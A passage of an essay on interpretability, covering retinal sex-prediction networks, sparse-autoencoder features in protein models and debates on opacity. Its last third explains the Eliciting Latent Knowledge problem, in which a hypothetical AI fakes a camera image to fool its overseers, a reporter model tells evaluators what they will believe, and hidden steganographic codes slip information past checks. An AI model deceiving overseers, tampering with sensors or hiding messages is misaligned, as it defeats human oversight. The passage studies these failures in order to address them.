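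To find out where the information was, Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a prediction. Eye doctors examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. For predictions of sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They don't show whether the disc's size, colour, shape or edge matters. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 97%.

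Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close, with an AUC of 93%. They were clinicians using a tool that requires no programming, and they had about a tenth as many training photographs as Google. Their network classified 86.5% of photographs correctly in the British data it was developed on, and 78.6% at a London eye hospital. At the hospital, it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of sharpest vision) but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one.

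Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the fovea. But the training photographs came mostly from healthy volunteers, so any visible disease might have caused errors, whichever part of the photograph the network used.

### From pictures of the network to features of the eye

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated such pictures only as a source of ideas, and then tested the ideas on eyes. They worked in four steps:

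1. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs. Its AUC was 66% on one set of new photographs and 73% on another, well below Google's.
2. They made attention maps and also altered photographs so that the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From this they wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses.
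3. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had not seen, and nine passed.
4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, and five passed.

The table gives the size of six of the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Hypothesis about men's eyes | Difference in 100 photographs | Difference in 400 photographs | Confirmed |
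|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the network of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More of the upper quadrant on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |

Every difference shrank in the larger sample, as usually happens when researchers keep only the results that look strong in a small sample, because some of those look strong by luck. This is why the fourth step was necessary. The confirmed differences are small. A difference of 0.30 means that a random man's photograph has more nodes than a random woman's about 58% of the time.

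Two of the five passed narrowly, with corrected p-values of 0.045 for total length and 0.048 for the upper quadrant. The reported values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Such tests are defensible when a hypothesis names a direction, but both results would have failed two-sided tests. The 500 test photographs came from only 367 people, and including several photographs of the same person makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

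Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of retinal photographs and tried to pick the man's from each pair. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. They then spent about 15 minutes on a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and their score rose to 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

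This result does not yet meet Michie's criterion for ultra-strong learning, because Delavari and colleagues had no comparison group that studied only examples. Some of the gain may come from the 50 pairs with feedback rather than from the features.

They point out that the trained people did about as well as the network, which they consider consistent with people having learned all they could from it. But similar scores are weak evidence of this, because people and the network may succeed on different photographs for different reasons.

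### How much of the accuracy the features account for

A Japanese group, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), started with measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes a formula that predicts sex from 42 measurements of each eye. Thirty-six describe colour at nine places, and the rest describe the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and its position relative to the fovea. In 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over, the formula reached an AUC of 80.4%. On average, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. Using a network, Delavari and colleagues also found a sex difference in the colouring around the disc, which makes that feature more credible.

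Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that a simple model captures. It is calculated like Garg's share of headroom, but with errors in place of scores. Here the naive error is 50%, and the lowest error is 3% if we take Google's 97% as the best achievable result. This gives a rough estimate of completeness for the 42 measurements of (50 − 19.6) / (50 − 3), or 65%.

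| Who or what tells the sexes apart | Pairs correct | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% | 34% |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 66% to 73% | 34% to 49% |
| Formula with 42 measurements | 80.4% | 65% |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 93% | 91% |
| Google's networks | 97% | 100% |

Features that people can name account for about two thirds of the improvement over guessing in Google's result, and nobody has yet identified what accounts for the remaining third. Features that people have learned to see account for only about one third of the improvement. These figures are rough because the studies used different cameras and populations.

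Completeness compares scores, so it can't show that Google's networks use any of these features. Delavari and colleagues say that the Japanese measurements came from clinical knowledge and that it is unclear whether a network relies on them. Someone could test this by changing one property of a photograph, such as the colour around the disc, and checking whether the predicted sex changes. The altered photographs in the second step above don't show which features the networks use, because many properties were changed at once.

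The named features have nevertheless produced a biological lead that the networks' accuracy alone did not. Yamashita and colleagues report that in one group of children their method was 56.3% accurate at an average age of 8.5 years and 73.1% accurate at 11.5, which suggests that sex hormones may change the retina around puberty. They also looked for a link between the formula and disease. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more "feminine" eyes than other women, but in an analysis of all the factors together, only sex was related to the formula's score.

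### Predicting a protein's shape without a theory of folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape very accurately from the sequence of amino acids. A program could do this without containing a theory of how proteins fold.

Suppose two amino acids are far apart in a protein's chain but touch when it folds, and one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel and the protein may stop working, unless a second mutation changes the other one as well. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related proteins from many species. Someone who compares thousands of sequences can infer that the positions touch without knowing anything about electric charge, and enough inferred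 contacts determine the protein's shape.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, note that AlphaFold's designers built this relationship into it. They consider AlphaFold extremely hard to interpret, but say that its predictions are still anchored in biochemistry. A theory of folding would have to explain the final shape and also the order in which the parts come together, the forces that move them, how long folding takes and why some chains fold wrongly. Predicting the final shape accurately doesn't answer those other questions, just as predicting orbits accurately did not require Newton's law.

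Protein language models learn from sequences alone. To train ESM-2, the best-studied family, researchers hide about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and the model predicts them from the rest. The training data contain no information about shape, but the model's activations contain a good deal of information about which amino acids touch. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in some models of this type, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this does not prove the models use structure to make their predictions.

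### How researchers match features to known biology

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the smallest version of ESM-2. The model represents each amino acid with 320 numbers at each of its six layers, and an autoencoder converts these into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label parts of proteins, such as sites that bind zinc.

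They scored each match with F1, which combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside a labelled region. Recall is normally the share of the labelled amino acids on which the feature is active, but this penalises features that are more specific than the labels. One feature activates on just two amino acids in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. All of its activations in the test set are inside such domains, so its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.011 and its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This feature is active in all 45 domains in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.

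They accept a match if F1 is above 0.5 in each half of the proteins. The table shows the best results for any one layer.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matching units | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| ESM-2's individual neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Features from ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The control with the shuffled network shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. The shuffled network's features still responded to individual types of amino acid, which an autoencoder can pick up from the input alone.

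However, the threshold is lenient. A feature that finds every labelled domain can pass even if almost two thirds of its activations fall outside the label. A match is also only a correlation, so Simon and Zou tested a few features by intervening on them. Some features are active on glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. When Simon and Zou increased these features at one glycine, ESM-2 became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later, where they had changed nothing. Features for glycine in general did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the features, but only for a very simple pattern.

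Features from larger models match more concepts. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features from the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 matched 233 of 476 concepts, while those from the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger collections of proteins. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), anyone can download the feature activations of a newer model, ESMC, for 6.8 billion proteins.

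Researchers have found similar features in models of DNA. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all the major branches of life. The Arc Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire used sparse autoencoders to find features in the model that mark the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that mark virus DNA inside bacterial genomes.

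The tools have been less successful with models of gene activity in single cells. Posner and colleagues cite an analysis in which the patterns inside such models reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Someone who inferred regulatory pathways from these models' features would therefore be describing correlations in the data. In another study they cite, the models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did.

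### Features that match nothing

Swiss-Prot labels account for less than 20% of the features in ESM-2. The rest may represent biology that nobody has labelled, patterns useful only to the model, or noise from the autoencoder. The first explanation is plausible because databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi contained only about 350 patterns in 2025.

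To describe features without relying on labelled regions, Simon and Zou gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, information about 40 proteins that activate a feature to different degrees. The model wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, so a typical description accounts for about half of the variation. A description can pass this test by naming the family of proteins that activates a feature, even if it doesn't include what the feature contributes to ESM-2's predictions. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) tries geometric labels for ESM-2's features instead.

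An unexpected activation can also reveal a gap in a database. One feature marks a single position in a pattern called the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot labels the Nudix box in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature, and another database, InterPro, already recorded the pattern in that protein. Another feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say those sites still need to be validated.

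Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms, which fairly describes most results so far. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Features linked to high stability picked out causes that chemists already knew, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, but also amino acids that nobody had previously connected with stability. These amino acids are still candidates, and the next step is to replace them in the laboratory and measure whether the nanobodies become less stable.

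*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with earlier experiments by other researchers. In these experiments, called deep mutational scanning, biologists make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The study trained autoencoders on unmutated proteins, matched the features to functions such as binding ATP (the molecule that powers most processes in cells), and counted the positions at which a mutation silences such a feature. The more positions a mutation silences, the more function the protein loses in the experiments, although the method used no experimental results in training. This is independent evidence that the features track something real, but it does not show that they add new knowledge, since ESM-2's ordinary outputs already predict the effects of mutations well.

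In January 2026 Goodfire claimed that interpretability had helped it identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A biomarker has to pass a test on patients whose data were not used to discover it, the kind of test that eliminated four of the last nine retinal hypotheses.

### Does opacity limit understanding?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 paper that weak evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, which she calls link uncertainty, limits what people can understand with the model more than its opacity does. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours are like them. Even quite mild preferences produce separate neighbourhoods. People can learn from this without knowing how the computer program works, but whether it explains segregation in a real city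 depends on evidence about why people there move.

Sullivan applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to understanding because doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces adds much less, however accurate it is, because nobody has established what in the photographs is related to orientation, or why.

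The retinal networks of 2018 were in a similar position to the network for faces. Later developments largely support Sullivan. Google's networks are still just as opaque, but researchers have learned more about how men's and women's eyes differ by measuring eyes.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. An opaque network may be enough for a weak kind of understanding, such as grasping that two things are related, but then the claim is modest. If understanding means being able to explain why something happens, people have to grasp the explanation, which they can't do if it exists only inside a network that nobody understands.

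The case of proteins suggests that each side is right about a different question. A biologist who wants to know why a mutation stops an enzyme from working can look at the shape AlphaFold predicts and see that the mutation blocks the place where the enzyme binds its target. The biologist doesn't need to know how AlphaFold works, as long as the predicted shape is right. But if the biologist wants to learn from AlphaFold how a sequence determines a shape, the network's opacity is the obstacle.

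Gambhir and colleagues lean towards the critics. They argue that people must interpret at least part of a model before they can connect it with existing knowledge, and that a genuine scientific discovery requires both steps. Jeannot (2026) writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that if scientists accepted opaque theories that only predict well, they would lose the ability to spot errors, apply ideas to other problems and tell where a theory will stop working.

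### Relying on tested predictions

A doctor who has to treat a patient may not need a theory. Many people hold that a medical model which has passed rigorous tests is good enough to use, whether or not anyone can explain it. Part of their case is that explanations have a poor record in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides and includes two examples:

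- Doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had had heart attacks, expecting to prevent deaths. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.
- Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible in cases of cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

In both cases the explanation sounded right, and only a test of the outcome revealed the mistake. An explanation of a network could mislead doctors in the same way, by making them trust the network for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

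People usually reply with a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network had the best AUC, 86%, compared with 77% for a standard statistical method. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

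Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other patterns of that kind it had learned.

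Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those patients would have received the same intensive care. The network correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. Defenders of tested prediction can rightly answer that this was the wrong test, and that a trial of the decisions themselves would have exposed the error. But some patients with asthma might have died in such a trial, and if few patients in the trial had asthma, a good average result could have hidden the harm.

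The case also gives Sullivan some support. Even the model with readable rules made the same mistake, because the data did not match the question. But doctors could read the rule, so they caught the error before anyone acted on it.

They could catch it only because they already knew about asthma. Even with a printout of everything a retinal network had learned, no eye doctor could yet say which rules were wrong. Testing such a network on different patients is more useful. For example, a test at a London eye hospital showed that Korot and colleagues' network did badly on diseased eyes.

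## The tampered camera and the model that reports what people would believe

Researchers can score a retinal network's predictions because they know the sex of every patient in their tests. For some questions, nobody knows the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case, in which an AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has a camera and many machines for stopping thieves, but people don't know how to operate the machines well enough to protect the diamond.

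The AI relies on a predictor that takes the first part of a camera recording and a plan (a sequence of actions for the machines) and predicts the rest of the recording. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks. The developers train another model to predict those judgements, and the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video people would like. Suppose it finds a plan under which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video appears to show the diamond on its pedestal, so people approve the plan.

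Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must take the picture into account to predict this video correctly, so it has latent knowledge of the theft. They want people to be able to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to give such answers, whatever form its knowledge takes internally.

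More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using several. But a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter answers questions. It is an extra output attached to the predictor and can use the predictor's activations. The obvious way to train it is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering. People then answer the questions they are sure about, and the reporter learns from their answers.

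This training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator takes the predictor's own record of what is happening and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

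The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a crooked picture | A picture with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect picture | The diamond | None they can trust | No | Yes |

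The first three cases can appear in the training data, and both reporters get them right. They differ only on the last case, which people can't label. If people labelled it anyway, they would say "yes", and training would favour the human simulator. Any labelling mistake that a model can predict has the same effect, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

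If training produces a human simulator, asking it questions doesn't protect the diamond. The AI will look for plans that make the reporter answer "yes", and faking a perfect camera picture is one such plan.

### The instrumental policy

Christiano had made a more general form of this argument in 2020, about the model that predicts what Alice will say. Suppose its trainers also want it to describe her thoughts, and they score each answer y to a question x with a loss L(x, y), where lower is better. Whatever loss they choose, they have to calculate it from things they can check. A model that knows enough about its training can therefore predict the loss and follow what Christiano called the instrumental policy:

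given x, output the y for which L(x, y) will be lowest

When the trainers ask whether Alice is happy, this model gives the answer it predicts they will find most believable. Its answers are true wherever the trainers could catch a mistake. The human simulator is the version of this policy for a loss that measures agreement with people's labels.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, the labels contain predictable errors. Second, a model that already predicts people can reuse that ability to predict their labels, while honest reporting needs new machinery to turn the model's internal record into words.

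The argument also applies to the astronomers in Flint's thought experiment, who have an accurate predictor of planetary positions but no theory of gravity. They could attach a reporter to the predictor and train the reporter on questions they can answer, such as which planet will be closest to the Sun in 100 days. Then they could ask why the planets move as they do. A direct translator and an instrumental reporter would answer the training questions equally well, but they would answer this one differently. The direct translator would describe the rule the predictor uses, while the instrumental reporter would give the explanation astronomers of the time would rate highest, perhaps one with crystal spheres.

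The planetary case is easier than the vault case in two ways. The astronomers can test any formula they are given against new observations, so a false law would often fail. The predictor has also learned only about planets, so a reporter would have to learn what astronomers believe from the question-and-answer training alone. But a formula that passes every test may still not be the one the network uses. The orbit experiments suggest that an honest reporter might have no law of gravity to describe, only a method for fitting ellipses. An instrumental reporter would still supply a law if the astronomers gave higher marks for one.

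### Why one imagined failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The breaker wins if the reporter's answer is clearly wrong and the model understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. The situation has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The remedy must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the AI without it.

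Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They can also test an idea on paper much faster than in an experiment. The drawback is that a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work. The method may still work on most real networks.

Most of their counterexamples use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities, such as whether a thief is present and what the camera shows, with probabilities that link each quantity to those it depends on. In these examples, the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues don't expect real neural networks to be this tidy, but they see no reason why a method that works on messy networks should fail in these simpler cases.

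### Labellers who know more

If people could label some cases that would fool an ordinary observer, the human simulator would get those cases wrong in training. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those and finds nothing wrong. Unlike a direct translator, a reporter that copies the observer's beliefs gets this case wrong.

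But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. Its reports would match the operator's labels. It would fail later, when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as a property of transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more science and then label harder cases. But even if the assistants are honest, as Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science. They compare the cost of training a stronger AlphaFold with the cost of training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the explaining system costs far more, people on a limited budget will always know less than the predictor, and a reporter can simulate the best-informed people the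 budget allows.

A more speculative remedy, imitative generalization, searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt that change and label the cases. This might give people the knowledge they lack, but the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds or thieves. People who adopted it could predict the video but might no longer know how to answer the question.

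### When the model has no concept of a diamond

Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. Othello-GPT is a mild case, because a short rule converts its "mine" and "yours" into people's black and white. If a predictor represented the vault as atoms, we would need a longer rule to pick out the diamond. A predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, such as by forecasting society from principles that don't involve what any individual wants.

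Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computations in large language models but cannot recognise many others, which may have no short explanation.

When an AI's concepts don't match people's, it can be hard to say what an honest answer would be. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while an AI predicts illness using viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever causes outbreaks like this. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a counterexample, because the question is too unclear.

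They consider only "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already have a clear meaning for people. For example, a predictor that represents the world as constantly changing fields may have no record of a chair as one lasting object. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the reporter should still say yes if nothing has happened to the chair and no if someone has swapped it for a copy. Similarly, the reporter can answer the question about the diamond without explaining how the theft worked, so narrow elicitation may be possible even where people can't grasp the concepts behind a prediction.

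The right way to match the two ontologies might be obvious to people once they found it, but Christiano and colleagues could not describe a procedure for recognising it in every case. They were very unsure whether this problem made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

### Penalties for complexity, computation and late information

The builder can also add a penalty to the training loss that falls more heavily on the human simulator. The simplest option is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain people's whole picture of the world, while a translator needs only a rule for each concept. This works if the predictor is small. But as the predictor becomes larger and further removed from human concepts, the translation rules can keep growing while the human picture stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator is simpler than the translator.

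A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to compute what a human would conclude. But looking up the answer could take a long time in a predictor with 10¹³ quantities, and the simulator would be faster if the training questions required little human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

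The builder could also penalise reporters for using information that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before the thief decides whether to take the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it has either fact will answer that the diamond is safe.

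The last penalty of this kind assumes that the translator works with only one particular predictor. A simulator only needs to find the video, so it should work with many predictors, and the builder could penalise it for that. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This takes very little memory if a few simple laws describe the predictor, as in a simulation of physics.

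### Consistency checks

People may notice that a reporter's answers are inconsistent even if each one looks reasonable. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* described a proposal by Sam Marks that uses such inconsistencies. A thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports a theft for each of the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe for the tenth, whereas a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth.

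The proposal penalises reporters whose answers change a lot when the situation changes only a little. Applying it requires a measure of how much the situation has changed, and the natural choice is the distance between the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store facts as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then change the activations slightly and the situation completely, so the proposal would penalise the direct translator.

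A reporter could also learn to pass the consistency checks by giving false answers that are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set of answers always exists, because consistency alone rarely determines what is true. They add that finding these answers might take more computation than honest translation, and they say their counterexample is far from conclusive.

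### Reports that are useful to another AI

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32. The most common idea among the winners was to reward the reporter if its answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. If two plans lead to the same video but only one includes a theft, a direct translator's answers help the other AI tell the plans apart, while a human simulator gives the same answers about both.

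However, a reporter can hide information in its wording, which is called steganography. It could output "the diamond is there" in one case and "the diamond is still there" in the other. Several entrants blocked this by allowing only short, fixed answers and checking that the answers were consistent with each other.

Even then, the reporter can encode hidden information in its answers to questions that people can't check. For example, it could use claims about the far side of the moon as a code. Excluding irrelevant questions rules out that example, but when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many relevant facts open too. The reporter can then encode information in which story it gives, out of all those that fit the video. Even its answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera can be part of the code. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that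 only this counterexample defeats, because the counterexample needs the further pessimistic assumption that such a code takes little compute.

Some entrants proposed examining the reporter itself. A human simulator must contain a model of people, so another AI might use its activations to predict human behaviour. The counterexample is a simulator that does the same calculations in scrambled form. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would scramble a network like this, but because it might, failing to find a model of people in a reporter doesn't prove that the reporter is honest.

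In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Whether ordinary training favours honesty

Many machine learning researchers expect the problem to be easier in practice. After seven years of conversations with them, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expect some training strategy to make capable models report their beliefs honestly. The predictor already has to work out what is happening, so translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but don't want to depend on it.

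*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews some evidence for the optimistic view. Networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If "say what is true" is simpler for a model than "say what this labeller would say", training may correct the labeller's mistakes. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' errors but copied others. Harris and colleagues argue that errors which follow a simple pattern are the most likely to survive. Agreeing with the user is an example, because it is an easy rule to learn and often earns a reward.

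Harris and colleagues propose telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then telling it in use that the evaluator is strict. In one test, a language model with about 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. Models trained without a description of the evaluator accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With accurate descriptions the rate fell to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs hardly improved.

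This is only weak evidence about the vault. When s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer got a higher reward than accepting it, so the model learned from many cases in which honesty got the highest reward. Trainers can arrange such cases for additions, because they know the sums, but not for a perfect picture of the diamond.

The bracket networks are also relevant to the objection, because their training settings strongly affected which rule they learned. Ordinary training can therefore favour one of two rules that fit the data, but nobody has shown that it would favour the honest one in a system like the SmartVault.

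### A definition of honesty, and what follows from it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an AI's decisions and its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the AI observes when making it. All other variables are latent for the AI, and the people who train it have their own observed and latent variables. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from that position.

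The important quantities in ELK are the ones that the people asking can't observe, because the reward can't depend on them directly. The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the developers have no record of sunshine, they can't check its answers about sunshine against the facts.

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, M\* for the real environment and Mᴬ for the AI's picture of it. The AI's beliefs are the probabilities that Mᴬ gives after the AI takes its observations o into account. For a question about a quantity Y, the answer y is

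- truthful if Y really equals y;
- honest if Pr(Y = y | o) in Mᴬ is at least as high as for any other value.

Suppose the AI gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%. "Sunshine" is the honest answer. If it is raining, that answer is honest but not truthful.

An AI is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in the environment's probabilities, such as a wind gauge jamming so that it always reads zero. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for an AI that is close enough to robustly capable, provided it is "in a position to correctly guess" the answer. They also prove that this condition holds exactly when the AI's observations settle the answer with certainty, so evidence that only makes theft very likely would not meet it.

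People can reward only what an evaluator believes to be true, even though the result seems to favour rewarding true answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI ends up dishonest. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the diamond has gone and 90% sure that the evaluator will believe it is there. Saying "there" earns the reward 90% of the time and saying "gone" only 10%, so an AI that maximises its reward will say "there". Random mistakes do less damage, because the AI can't predict when they will happen.

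The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. During training, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe" lead to the same best answers. If the training strategy does not favor one AI over another when both are equally capable on the training data, it may therefore produce one that simulates the evaluator. This generalizes the argument from the vault, and the evaluator can be any checking process, including another AI.

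The theorem covers only strategies that are "indifferent" between two AIs, which the paper defines as strategies that, for all the developers know, could produce either one. It therefore shows that the simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any strategy that uses feedback on behaviour alone. But two strategies with the same feedback can favour different kinds of network, and the theorem doesn't cover one that reliably favours honest networks. The researchers who expect ordinary training to work could accept the theorem and deny that real training is indifferent.

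Friedl and colleagues also make some simplifying assumptions:

- The AI and its developers divide the world into the same quantities, which sets ontology mismatch aside.
- The AI is never wrong about what it observes.
- For the theorems about capable AIs and learnable mistakes, the AI makes a single decision, which affects nothing but its reward.

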